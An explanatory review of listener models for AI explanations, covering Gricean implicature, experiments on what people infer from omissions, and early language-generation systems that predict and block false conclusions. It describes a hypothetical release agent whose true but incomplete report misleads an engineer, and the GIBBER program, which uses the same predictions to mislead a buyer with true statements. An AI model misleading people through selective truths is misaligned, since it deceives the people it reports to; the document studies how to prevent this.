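# Listener models for AI explanations that do not suggest false conclusions

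## How can a true explanation suggest something false?

A listener model is an explanation system's representation of what the listener already knows and will conclude from each thing the system might say. Researchers have built such models since the 1980s, first as hand-written rules, later as probabilistic models of conversation, and most recently by using large language models to simulate the listener. One use for them is to catch explanations that contain only true statements but leave the reader believing something false.

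A true explanation can suggest something false because explanations are selective. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and found that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. Instead, people select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. For example, nobody explains the explosion of the Challenger space shuttle by saying that the atmosphere contains oxygen, even though that is true. But listeners know that someone selected the causes they are given, and they also draw conclusions from that selection.

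An AI agent that manages a company's software releases might roll back a new version, restoring the old one, because the new version failed a latency test, which measures response time, and also set off a security alert. If the agent reports only "I rolled back because the latency test failed," the report is true, but an engineer who reads it will conclude that latency was the only cause. The engineer will then speed up the slow code and may well release the new version again with the security problem still in it.

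### What the words mean and what the listener concludes

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of the gap between that sentence and the engineer's conclusion. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined two people talking about a friend who has taken a job in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on. The other replies that he is doing quite well, that he likes his colleagues, and that he hasn't been to prison yet. The literal content of the last remark, the meaning of its words alone, is just that the friend has stayed out of prison. The speaker has plainly suggested something more, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal. Grice coined the word implicature for this added suggestion. For the listener, an implicature is a conclusion drawn from the speaker's choice of utterance, beyond its literal content.

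Grice traced implicatures to people's expectation that each participant in a conversation will contribute what its shared purpose requires at that stage. He called this the cooperative principle and placed four groups of maxims under it. Under the maxims of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Under quality, they should be truthful, which means not saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. The only maxim of relation is "Be relevant." Under manner, speakers should express themselves clearly, briefly and in an orderly way. Grice saw all this as a special case of sensible cooperation. Someone helping to mend a car who is told that the job needs four screws should hand over four, rather than two or six. Someone helping to make a cake should not hand over a good book, or salt instead of sugar.

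Listeners assume that a speaker is following the maxims and work out what he must believe if he is. The engineer reasons roughly as follows. The agent knows that the engineer wants to know why the release came down, and it can see the full record of the night. A security alert would obviously matter. If one had played a part, a cooperative agent would have mentioned it, because the maxim of Quantity requires it. The agent mentioned only latency, so latency was the only reason. Few people go through these steps consciously, but Grice required only that such an argument be available to support the intuition.

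The false conclusion depends largely on the assumption that the agent can see the full record. In another of Grice's examples, a man planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less specific than he needs, so he concludes that the speaker does not know the town. Similarly, an engineer who thought the agent could see only performance tests would infer much less about security from its report.

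Grice's scheme is better at explaining implicatures after the fact than at predicting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example "Some athletes smoke," which listeners usually take to suggest that not all athletes do. The Gricean explanation is that a speaker in a position to say "all" would have said it. But the speaker might also have said "several" or "13% of all athletes", and listeners do not conclude that those stronger statements are false. Their conclusion depends on which alternatives, or other things the speaker could have said, they compare the sentence with. The maxims alone do not determine which alternatives count. A philosophical theory can leave that open, but a program that forecasts an engineer's conclusions needs some way to choose the alternatives.

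### Cancelling an implicature

A speaker can take back an implicature without contradiction, unlike a logical consequence of what they said. Suppose a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is open, or at least may be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), the passer-by can remove that suggestion by adding "but I don't know whether it is open". *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, 2022) illustrates the contrast with the sentence "Peter and Mary went shopping." This suggests that the two went together, and a speaker can consistently add "but not together", though not that Mary stayed at home.

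The agent can likewise cancel the suggestion that the failed latency test was its only reason. It can consistently say, "I rolled back because the latency test failed, though that was not the only reason." It cannot cancel the claim that the test failed, because "I rolled back because the latency test failed, though the test did not fail" is a contradiction. Context can also cancel a suggestion. If the company's report form has separate boxes for performance and security, the original sentence in the performance box suggests nothing about security.

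Rephrasing alone rarely helps because, as Grice observed, most implicatures depend on what a remark says rather than on its exact wording. "The failed latency test made me roll back" would mislead the engineer as badly as the original. The speaker usually has to change what the sentence says, most often by adding to it. Blocking means adding or changing words so that the listener no longer draws a false conclusion that the speaker has predicted.

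### Three routes to a false conclusion

Grice noted that what a speaker says may be true while what he implicates is false. A false implicature is one that is untrue, whether or not the speaker intended it. Explanations can produce one in at least three ways.

When an explanation leaves something out, listeners infer that it was absent. In the rollback report, the agent leaves out the security alert, and the engineer concludes that there was none, or none that mattered. When the omitted item is a cause, this inference is an exhaustive reading, in which the listener assumes that the causes mentioned were the only ones.

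Listeners also take a mention as a sign of importance. "I rolled back the new hire's release because the latency test failed" suggests that the new hire's inexperience had something to do with it, even if the agent mentioned the new hire only to identify the release. Grice noted that surplus information can mislead hearers who assume there must be some point to it. Miller describes supporting experiments by the psychologists Tetlock and Boettger, who asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme, higher for the 3-hour student and lower for the 31-hour one. Tetlock and Boettger argued that participants had assumed the extra facts were relevant. In a later study, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the information was a random selection from David's history,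 and the effect disappeared. This follow-up is stronger evidence because it links the error to what people assume about the speaker and makes distraction an unlikely explanation.

Finally, listeners read a special case as the general rule. "I rolled back because response times passed 300 milliseconds" suggests that the agent will roll back any release that passes 300 milliseconds, but that limit applied only to the payment service. According to Miller, explanations help people to generalise about how a system behaves, so they should need fewer explanations over time. He counts this as a benefit, and normally it is, but it misleads listeners when the case was exceptional and the explanation omits that fact. The research he cites concerns learning from explanations in general, so it is only indirect evidence that listeners mistake special cases for general rules.

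The remedies conflict. An agent can guard against the exhaustive reading by adding detail, but the engineer may take that detail to be important. If the agent pasted in the whole log, it would omit nothing, but the engineer would have to guess which of several hundred lines mattered.

### Lies, ambiguities and deliberate misleading

The traditional definition, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The agent's report is not a lie under this definition, because the latency test did fail and the agent does not believe otherwise. Even a malicious implicature falls outside the definition. In *Lying and Insincerity*, Marsili describes a student who truthfully tells the dean that the professor was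 sober during yesterday's lecture, which slanders the professor by implying that he is sometimes drunk when he teaches.

Ordinary speakers distinguish lying from misleading less strictly than philosophers do. Wiegmann and colleagues gave 400 participants fourteen short stories in which a speaker implicated something they believed to be false, and in ten of the stories the participants judged that the speaker had lied. Their ratings closely matched how committed they thought the speaker was to the truth of the implicature. Because the speakers all believed their implicatures were false, the result does not show that people would call an honest oversight a lie. It does suggest that an engineer who suspects the agent of leaving out the alert on purpose may care little whether the omission counts as lying or misleading.

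An ambiguity concerns the literal content. Grice's example, "He is in the grip of a vice", may describe a man with a bad habit or a man with his hand caught in a tool, and a listener who picks the wrong reading has misunderstood what the speaker said. In the rollback report, "the latency test failed" could mean that the release was too slow or that the test program crashed before it measured anything. The agent can fix this by choosing a phrase with only one meaning, such as "the release responded too slowly." The missing security alert is a separate problem, because the engineer can understand every word correctly and still conclude that latency was the only cause.

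A speaker can deliberately mislead by saying something true that leads the listener to infer something false. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on lying, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she has not seen him, when in fact she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. Some use "false implicature" only for deliberate cases like this, but in its wider sense the term also covers unintentional ones. For example, a speaker who does not realise that "some athletes smoke" suggests "not all" may mislead people without knowing it.

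The relevant case here is a speaker who wants the listener to understand correctly but may fail to foresee what the listener will infer. A dishonest speaker could also use an accurate listener model, to find the true statement that would mislead most effectively. Miller concludes that people who build explaining systems must consider what users could infer from an explanation, "both correctly and incorrectly."

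### The basic method

To avoid suggesting something false, the system drafts an explanation, uses its listener model to predict what the listener would conclude from it, and checks those conclusions against the information it has. If one is false, the system revises the wording and repeats the prediction, since the new wording may carry implicatures of its own. In the 1980s the computer scientist Aravind Joshi included a requirement of this kind in a revised version of Grice's maxim of Quality, and later models attach a probability to each conclusion. In the rollback example, the agent predicts that the engineer will think latency was the only cause. Its record also lists a security alert as a cause, so it tries "I rolled back because the latency test failed and a security alert fired." It may then predict that the engineer will think the rollback required both events. If either would have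 been enough, the agent needs to add that to the explanation.

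## What do people infer from what an explanation mentions and omits?

To predict what a listener will conclude, a system needs information about which conclusions people actually draw. Psychologists and linguists have measured some of these conclusions, mostly using toys, short films and invented stories. A few recent studies have looked at how people interpret explanations of AI decisions.

### Which cause the speaker cites

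*Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) describes two experiments on what listeners learn from a speaker's choice of cause. It introduces them with an example in which Suzy must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she knows one subject well and the other badly, but has forgotten which. When Suzy says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", the flatmate can infer that anatomy was probably her weak subject, although Suzy has not said so.

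Both experiments build on an earlier finding about speakers. When an outcome needs two causes together (a conjunctive structure), people tend to cite the abnormal one, which was unlikely or broke a rule. When either cause is enough on its own (a disjunctive structure), they tend to cite the normal one. Kirfel and colleagues reasoned that listeners who share these habits can infer whether the cited cause was normal if they know the structure, and can infer the structure if they know which cause was normal.

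The first experiment included 154 people, after the researchers excluded 56 of the 210 they had recruited online for failing checks. Some watched two billiard balls head for blockers, one of which let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both balls got through, and a third ball went through a gate. Others watched two employees enter an office and set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. Participants first chose which cause better explained the outcome. They then learned that a fictional participant had seen a similar scene and cited one cause, and they rated how abnormal they thought that cause was, from 0 (normal) to 100 (abnormal). The average rating was 85 when the outcome had needed both causes and 41 when either would have sufficed. Results were similar for unlikely events and broken rules.

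The second experiment, with 143 participants after exclusions, reversed the task. Participants knew which cause was abnormal, but the picture hid whether the outcome had needed both causes. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that it had, they averaged 74 when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one.

These inferences could mislead the engineer in the rollback example. Suppose the engineer can see that a latency test failed, which happens every week, and that a security alert fired, which almost never happens. If the agent cites only the alert, the engineer may conclude that both problems were needed to trigger the rollback. If that is wrong, the engineer may fix one problem and release the version with the other still in it.

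Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives a benchmark for how strong such inferences should be. When participants in the second experiment chose explanations themselves, 87% cited the abnormal cause in the conjunctive scene and 33% in the disjunctive one. A listener who knows these rates and starts with even odds should therefore conclude:

P(both needed | abnormal cause cited) = 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) ≈ 0.73

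That is almost exactly the average answer of 74. When the speaker cites the normal cause, the same rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Kirfel and colleagues print 0.275 for this case, but that is the probability of a disjunctive structure after an *abnormal* cause. Participants' average of 27 was therefore cautious, meaning closer to 50 than the rule predicts. They were also cautious in the first experiment, where they answered 85 and 41 although their own choices imply 89 and 32. Slider positions are a rough measure of probability, but a system that assumes a perfect Bayesian listener may overestimate how firmly people draw some conclusions.

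*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reproduces the direction of both inferences in a formal model. The experiments were narrow because Ben could cite only one of two causes, and participants had just made the same choice themselves. Participants also knew both causes had occurred, so the results do not show whether people assume an unmentioned cause was absent.

### What a teacher leaves out

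Some of the best evidence that people take an omission as a sign that there is nothing more to mention comes from children. For *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) built a toy from plastic pipes with four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played music and another part contained a mirror. In a science museum, 85 children aged four to six were introduced to the toy in one of four ways and then played with it alone.

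| What the adult did first | Kinds of action the child tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak: "This is how my toy works!" | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off to do something else | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Seemed to discover the squeak by accident | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Showed the toy without demonstrating anything | 6.15 | n/a | 1.15 |

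Children whose teacher finished the lesson explored and discovered less. Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as a reasonable inference. A helpful teacher who knows the toy will choose the demonstration that best leads the child to the truth. If the toy had four functions, she would show all four, so a demonstration of one suggests that there are no others. The inference fails if she has only just found the toy or has to leave early, because then the omission has another explanation. Grice's traveller in France reasoned similarly about what his informant knew. The statistical test compared the taught children with the other three groups combined, so it does not establish that they differed from each group individually.

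A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether they draw the same conclusion from lessons meant for someone else. Children found an average of 0.50 other functions after a direct lesson and 0.75 after overhearing the same lesson given to another child. They found 1.00 after seeing the adult squeak the toy for her own amusement and 1.31 after overhearing a lesson to their own parent. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children assumed another child knew about as much as they did, whereas an adult might need a different lesson. They could not rule out that children paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, although those children learned the squeak equally well. If adults reason the same way, what they infer from a report written for a colleague will depend on how similar they think the colleague's knowledge is to their own.

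By the age of six, children also rate a teacher lower for leaving things out. In *Sins of omission* (2014), Gweon, Pelton and colleagues let six- and seven-year-olds play with a toy until they knew everything it did. The children then watched a puppet teacher demonstrate the toy's wind-up mechanism to another puppet. For one group, the mechanism was the toy's only function, while for the other, the toy also had lights, a spinning globe and music, which the teacher did not show. The two demonstrations were identical, but children who knew about the missing functions rated the teacher about 1.1 standard deviations lower, which is a large difference. The rating scale ran from 1 to 20, according to MIT News' *The whole truth*.

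The same teacher then showed the children one function of a new toy. Those who had earlier caught him leaving things out explored it more widely than those who had seen him give a complete demonstration. The earlier omission had made them less likely to assume that the new lesson covered everything. If engineers respond in the same way, one who discovers that the agent left out a security alert may stop assuming that its reports are complete, even when they are. Telling people everything has a drawback too, since MIT News also describes a study in which children preferred teachers who skipped what the children already knew.

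### When a description suggests a cause

A speaker can suggest a cause without offering an explanation. The linguist Andrew Kehler compares "The boss fired the employee who was embezzling money" with "The boss fired the employee who has red hair." Readers conclude from the first sentence that the boss fired the employee for embezzling, but they do not usually conclude from the second that hair colour was the reason. The grammar is the same in both, and each description literally only identifies the employee.

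In *Conversational Eliciture in a Bayesian Model of Language Interpretation*, Kehler calls the causal conclusion a conversational eliciture, because the speaker's choice of description elicits it. He attributes the conclusion to the general strategies people use to build a coherent picture of the world, which also help them connect one clause with the next. He argues that it is not an implicature. Listeners often look for an implicature because a remark would otherwise break one of Grice's maxims, but the embezzling sentence need not break any, since it can be true, relevant and enough to identify the employee. Listeners also don't need the causal link to complete the sentence's meaning, whereas they must supply a place to understand "It is raining."

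Kehler and Hannah Rohde tested whether this inference affects how people interpret pronouns. Participants read sentences like the two about the boss and continued the story, sometimes starting from a pronoun they were given. Readers who already have a reason for the firing don't need the next sentence to give one, which may change whom they expect that sentence to be about. As predicted, the suggested cause affected whom people took the pronoun to refer to, but not how likely they were to use a pronoun for a particular person. Kehler's two-page summary gives no sample size or effect size, so it is better evidence that the inference exists than of how strong it is.

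Kehler's distinction matters for a program that has to predict false conclusions. In the rollback report, the phrase "the new hire's release" might suggest that inexperience played a part, even if the engineer needs the phrase to tell which release the agent means. A program that looked only for breaches of Grice's maxims would miss this. To catch it, the program would also need enough world knowledge to recognise that inexperience, unlike a release number, is a plausible cause of a bad release.

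Redundant remarks are closer to Grice's own cases. Ryzhova (2026), in *Factors that affect derivation of atypicality inferences in humans*, studies what readers infer when a speaker mentions something the readers would have assumed anyway. For example, if a story about a restaurant visit mentions that someone ate there, readers may infer that this person does not usually eat there. Similarly, an agent that reports "I ran the tests before the release" may suggest that it normally skips them.

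### Misread explanations of AI decisions

Many explanations of AI decisions are charts or lists, and people read too much into these as well. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw three explanations of one applicant's score:

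- A feature-importance chart showed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the score.
- A counterfactual explanation listed the smallest changes that would have produced a different result.
- A set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how the score would change if one fact varied and the rest stayed the same.

The interviewers asked the same four questions about each explanation, and no explanation contained the answers to all four. Participants generally understood what the explanations showed, but they rarely noticed when an answer was missing. Seven of the nine participants wrongly inferred that the features in the counterfactual had mattered most to the original score. A counterfactual lists the smallest set of changes that would change the result, and that set may leave out an important feature. One participant reasoned that the applicant's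 number of loans must have helped, partly because the list of changes did not include it.

All nine also assumed that the curves for one applicant would hold for others, which is direct evidence that people mistake a special case for a general rule. Four participants misread the feature-importance chart, thinking the size and sign of a feature's contribution showed what would happen if the feature changed. One said of three features with negative contributions that "we need to increase them."

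Mistakes like these matter when people act on an explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who tries to make the changes suggested by a counterfactual explanation. She may assume the advice will still hold if other facts about her change in the meantime. With a complex model it may not, so she could make every suggested change and still not get the loan.

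Xuan and colleagues then measured the problem in an online study with 316 participants, who saw either feature-importance charts or ICE curves. Each participant answered ten questions, and for six of them the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation." People who saw only the explanation and a short note about what it communicated gave that response 28.7% of the time for feature-importance charts and 16.4% for ICE curves. Those who saw feature-importance charts answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly.

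The test may exaggerate the problem, because asking a question suggests that it has an answer. But participants in other groups asked a chatbot their own questions, and 77.5% of these sought information the explanation could not provide. Explanations that are easy to read may even worsen the problem. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), an earlier study of 200 people and four types of explanation, Xuan and colleagues found that people were especially likely to over-interpret the explanations they understood best, and were overconfident when they did.

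The online study also tested two ways of correcting these misreadings. One chatbot told participants when the explanation they were shown didn't answer their question, and why. Another then also showed them an explanation that did. Everyone took the final test without a chatbot.

| Share of unanswerable questions that participants recognised | Feature-importance chart | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
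| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot stated the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot stated the limits and showed a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With feature-importance charts, participants' accuracy on answerable questions also rose, to about 80%, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. The interviews suggest that extra information does little unless someone also points out the mistake. When participants saw all three explanations side by side, some took a second chart as confirming their misreading of the first. If that is typical, an agent that has already misled an engineer may need to mention the alert and also say explicitly that latency was not the only cause. The online study had no group that received only the extra explanation, so the evidence on this point comes from nine people.

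People may also judge an explanation by what they already believe matters. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants rated an AI that assessed whether situations were dangerous. Their ratings were about the same whether or not the scenes' backgrounds varied. This may be because participants judged whether each feature was relevant to danger instead of whether the AI was using it, though the study did not test this directly.

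### How much these inferences vary

People differed in how they chose and interpreted explanations, even in the simple billiard and office scenes. In the second experiment by Kirfel and colleagues, 80 of the 143 participants followed the usual pattern when they chose explanations themselves, citing the abnormal cause in the conjunctive scene and the normal one in the disjunctive scene. Another 44 always cited the abnormal cause, and 16 always cited the normal one. The cause Ben cited shifted the average answer by 59 points in the first group, but by only about 31 in each of the other two.

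Kirfel and colleagues think that listeners consider what they themselves would have said, and illustrate this with assumed probabilities for the first two groups. But their calculation repeats the earlier mistake with Bayes' rule. The correct calculation predicts a shift of about 50 points for both groups, so the difference between them still needs an explanation. Because of this difference, a listener model based on the average person will predict too small a shift for some listeners and too large a shift for others.

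Age matters more for judging a teacher's omission than for drawing a conclusion from it. Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, had children rate one puppet teacher who showed everything a toy did and another who left out three functions. The 28 six- and seven-year-olds told them apart whichever teacher they saw first. The 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the fully informative teacher first. Yet in the experiments by Bonawitz and colleagues, children of about the same age treated missing demonstrations as evidence. Gweon and Asaba suspect that younger children have trouble thinking of what the teacher could have done instead. They cite a similar result with sentences, in which four-year-olds accepted "the cat and the cow are sleeping" when a dog was asleep too, but children rejected the sentence when it included "only".

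Two-year-olds also explore less after a lesson. *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, by Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, found this in American children, and then in a second study that included Yucatec Mayan children, who learn mainly by watching others. *Not by number alone* tested how adults judge a teacher who leaves something out, using 15 versions of the toy task. Their ratings depended on how many functions the teacher showed, how valuable the functions were and what the teacher knew.

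All nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed misread the shape of an ICE curve as a sign of how important a feature was, but only one wrongly assumed that a counterfactual's effect would continue if the applicant went beyond the suggested change. Nine people are too few to estimate how common each mistake is, and both the interviews and the online study used a single credit scenario with mostly non-technical participants. Xuan and colleagues note that experts also make unfounded assumptions about AI explanations, though not necessarily the same ones.

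## How did early programs predict and block false conclusions?

The first programs to predict what a listener would conclude were built before most of the experiments that measured listeners' conclusions. The programs' designers wrote rules for the inferences they expected people to make, and each program applied those rules to its own draft. Most of this work came from natural-language generation, the branch of computer science that builds programs to write text.

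### Assuming that nothing is special

In *Preventing False Inferences* (1984), Joshi, Webber and Weischedel applied Joshi's revision of Grice's maxim of Quality to programs that answer questions. Grice's maxim requires speakers to avoid saying what they believe to be false. Joshi's revision requires speakers who plan to say anything that may suggest a falsehood to also "provide further information to block it." Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet, because a listener might conclude almost anything. Joshi and colleagues therefore looked for false conclusions that a program could foresee with modest effort.

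One kind of false conclusion comes from assuming that a case is typical. Suppose someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, but unlike most associate professors, he doesn't have tenure (a permanent post). A listener who hears only "Yes" will probably assume that he has tenure, just as someone who hears that Tweety is a bird assumes that Tweety can fly. A helpful speaker says, "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure."

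Joshi and colleagues express this as a default rule, which logicians use for conclusions that hold unless something contradicts them. R is the respondent, Q is the questioner and c is the individual they are discussing:

told(R, Q, B(c)) and (most x)[B(x) → F(x)] and not told(R, Q, not F(c)) : M(F(c)) ⇒ F(c)

In words, Q will conclude that c is F if R has told Q that c is a B, most Bs are F, R has not told Q that c is an exception, and F(c) is consistent with what Q knows. The M means "it is consistent to assume". If B is "associate professor" and F is "has tenure", the rule predicts that Q will believe Sam has tenure. The program's records show that Sam does not have tenure, so it adds the clause about tenure. The clause blocks the inference because the rule applies only when R has not mentioned the exception.

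A similar default could apply to the rollback report. If most rollbacks have a single cause, an engineer who hears only about the failed latency test will assume that it was the only cause of this rollback.

The same kind of reasoning leads people to mistake a special case for a general rule. Suppose a new user of a mail program asks how to leave it. Because this user has read all the messages they selected, pressing the return key is enough. Otherwise, they would have to type QUIT. The answer "You can type a carriage return" is true, but the user will take it as the general method and get stuck another day. The expert should explain that the shortcut works because the user has read all the selected messages. Joshi and colleagues also have the expert mention QUIT, but they attribute that to Grice's maxim of quantity, since a good teacher would include it anyway.

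Other false conclusions come from what people expect of an expert. Near the end of term, a student asks whether they can drop a course. It is too late, so the direct answer is "No." But the student expects an adviser to realise that they are doing badly and want a way out, and will take a bare "No" to mean that there isn't one. If the adviser knows that the student could take an incomplete and finish the work later, the answer should mention it. The right answer depends on what the adviser knows about the student's options:

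| Would dropping the course solve the problem? | Other options | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | Yes, and it is the only way |
| Yes | A better one | Yes, but there is a better way |
| No | One that works | No, but something else will |
| No | None | No, and nothing else will either |

Earlier programs had dealt with a related problem, in which the question reveals the asker's mistake. Someone who asks how many French students failed a course assumes that the course had French students. If it had none, the answer "None" is true but may suggest that French students did well. A system called CO-OP pointed out the mistaken assumption instead. The question about Sam doesn't reveal a mistake, so the program has to predict the false conclusion from the answer it is about to give.

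### Checking only what is in focus

Joshi and colleagues limit the work by checking predicted conclusions only against the knowledge in focus, meaning the facts the program uses to answer the question directly. These facts are relatively few, and the program has to look them up anyway. The restriction also helps explain why the answer about Sam mentions tenure instead of some other fact about him.

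Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the program misses any false conclusion that it could detect only by using facts that are not in focus. This could be serious for the rollback agent. If the engineer asks what happened with the latency test, only the test results may be in focus. The agent would then have no reason to check the security log, and would not detect that its answer suggests latency was the only cause. Joshi and colleagues say they still need to define more precisely which facts are in focus. That definition determines which false conclusions the program can detect.

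### Cutting an explanation down safely

Joshi and colleagues start with a short answer and add to it. Horacek, in *Exploiting Conversational Implicature for Generating Concise Explanations* (1991), starts with a complete explanation and removes as much as possible. Horacek's program explained the decisions of OFFICE-PLAN, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) for assigning employees to rooms. It works as follows:

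1. List all the facts and rules behind the decision.
2. Choose a subset of them as a candidate explanation, starting with the smallest.
3. Simulate what the listener would infer from the candidate, given what they already know.
4. Check that the candidate states every item on the full list, or that the listener already knows it or would infer it.
5. Check that none of the simulated inferences produces a contradiction.
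6. Use the candidate if it passes both checks, and otherwise try the next one.

Horacek calls this an anticipation feedback loop. The loop tries the smallest subsets first, so the first candidate to pass should be the most concise. Every candidate must include any rule the listener does not know, since people cannot guess that an unfamiliar rule applies.

The simulated listener makes three kinds of inference from the conversation:

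- **From one thing to its opposite number.** If the question mentions two things of the same kind and the explanation adds a fact about only one, the listener concludes that the fact is untrue of the other.
- **From a rule to a fact.** If the explanation states a general rule, the listener assumes that it applies to anyone in the question who could fit it.
- **From a fact to a rule.** If the explanation states a fact and the listener knows exactly one rule that would make it relevant, they take that rule to be the reason.

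After the listener has made one of these inferences, the program allows only the contrast inference and ordinary logical substitution.

In Horacek's example, someone asks why A was given room B instead of room C. The full explanation is that group leaders must be in single rooms, A is a group leader, B is a single room, and C is a double room.

A novice knows none of this, so the program first tries the rule alone: "Group leaders must be in single rooms." A is the only person in the question, so the novice infers that A is a group leader. Since A is in room B, B must be a single room. The novice has learned something about B but nothing about C, so he or she concludes by contrast that C is not a single room. If the office has only single and double rooms, C must be a double. The novice has all four parts and believes nothing false, so one sentence is enough.

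An expert on office planning knows the rule but not the facts about this office, so the program chooses "A is a group leader." The expert recognises which rule makes this relevant and infers the rest as the novice did. A local employee who knows the facts but not the rule gets the same sentence as the novice but has much less to infer.

Horacek's program uses implicatures to convey true information and also checks for false ones. If C were also a single room, but someone else already had it, the same contrast inference would make the novice think C was a double. The program should then reject the one-sentence explanation and try a longer one.

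But relying on the listener to infer unstated facts is risky. If Horacek wrongly predicts that the listener will infer a fact, the listener never learns it, whereas wrongly predicting a false conclusion, as Joshi and colleagues might, only adds an unnecessary clause. A real novice might well fail to work out three facts about the office from one sentence about group leaders, and Horacek reports no test with readers.

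### When a correction causes another mistake

Other programs planned several statements together, because each could change how the listener understood the others. *What You Infer Might Hurt You* (Zukerman, 1992) described a planner for teaching high-school algebra. The planner reasoned backward from what a student should learn to the statements that might teach it, then forward from each statement to anything else the student might conclude. Each inference rule had a probability that the student would draw the conclusion. Zukerman took several rules from studies of students' mistakes.

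One lesson covered simplifying brackets by adding the terms inside before multiplying, so that 2(3 + 5) becomes 2 × 8. This also works for like terms, as in 2(3x + 5x), but not for 2(4x + 9y). The student in the example knows the method works for numbers but wrongly believes it works for all algebraic expressions.

The planner predicts two opposite errors that a student may make if told only that the method applies to like terms. The student may generalise the method to all algebraic expressions, or may conclude that it works *only* for like terms and therefore not for numbers. Zukerman calls the second error a uniqueness implicature, and it closely resembles the exhaustive reading of a cause. The planner blocks it by beginning with "In addition to Numbers" and blocks the overgeneralisation by ending with "but it does not always apply to Algebraic Expressions."

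A later system, WISHFUL-II, searched for the best combination of statements. Zukerman and McConachy's *Discourse Planning as an Optimization Process* (1994) illustrates this with a description of wallabies for someone who knows a little about kangaroos. Comparing the two animals conveys several facts at once but also suggests that they are the same height. The program therefore writes, "They are like kangaroos, but they are 3 ft. tall."

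In their most instructive example, the program has to tell the reader that wallabies and kangaroos both hop. A reader who knows the animals are similar and is told only that wallabies hop will infer that kangaroos do too, but may also infer that wombats hop, which is false. Adding that wombats do not hop would correct this, but the program predicts that it would also make the reader doubt that kangaroos hop.

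WISHFUL-II finds three combinations that work. The shortest combines the statement that wallabies hop with an example of an animal that doesn't, Wimpy, a wombat the reader knows. The program predicts that this one example will correct the mistake about wombats without casting doubt on kangaroos. The next shortest keeps the general statement that wombats don't hop and supports the one about wallabies with the example of Wally, the reader's toy wallaby. A program that only added a denial for every predicted error would have missed the risk of casting doubt on kangaroos.

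The program could also minimise either the number of statements or the amount of background the reader needed. The most concise description of wallabies mentioned a pouch and then had to explain that a pouch is like a pocket, while the version that needed the least background avoided the word "pouch".

### The same predictions in the service of persuasion

*Using Plausible Inference Rules in Description Planning* (Cawsey, 1991) describes GIBBER, a program that chose one statement at a time. It scored each possible statement by how far the user's likely inferences from it would advance the program's goal. In one example, the goal is to convey five facts about a bicycle called the Cascade: its saddle, tyres, weight, type of gears and number of gears.

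GIBBER begins with "The Cascade is a kind of mountain bike," which lets the user infer what kind of saddle and tyres it has. It then compares the Cascade with the Trek-800, a bicycle the user knows. The comparison conveys two more facts but wrongly suggests that the Cascade has 21 gears, as the Trek-800 does. GIBBER then corrects this error with its last statement, "It has 18 gears."

GIBBER corrects this mistake because the number of gears is one of the facts it has to convey. When Cawsey changes the goal to giving the user a good impression of the bicycle, GIBBER leaves the correction out. This user likes black bicycles with 21 gears of a particular make. GIBBER again compares the Cascade with the Trek-800, adds that a black bicycle familiar to the user is a Cascade, and mentions the make of the gears. Every statement is true, but the user will probably believe that the Cascade has 21 gears.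 Cawsey notes that the program need not block false inferences that serve its goals, and concedes that the ethics of this "might be doubted". Dale and Reiter write in *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* that Anthony Jameson's earlier program Imp also slanted its statements to mislead without lying.

GIBBER used the same inference rules for both descriptions, so accurately predicting a listener's conclusions does not by itself make a program honest. The program must also aim to avoid creating false beliefs, even about matters it was not asked to explain.

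Cawsey admits that the predictions are error-prone but argues that this is tolerable if users can ask follow-up questions. However, follow-up questions help confused users more than confidently wrong ones, who have no reason to ask. In interviews by Xuan and colleagues, people rarely noticed that an explanation had not answered their question, which suggests the problem is common.

### Saying too much

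A description can also mislead by including more than the listener needs. In *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Conversational Implicatures* (1990), Reiter considers a speaker who wants someone to sit by the only table in view. "Sit by the table" is enough. "Sit by the brown wooden table" identifies the same table, but the listener may assume that its colour and material matter.

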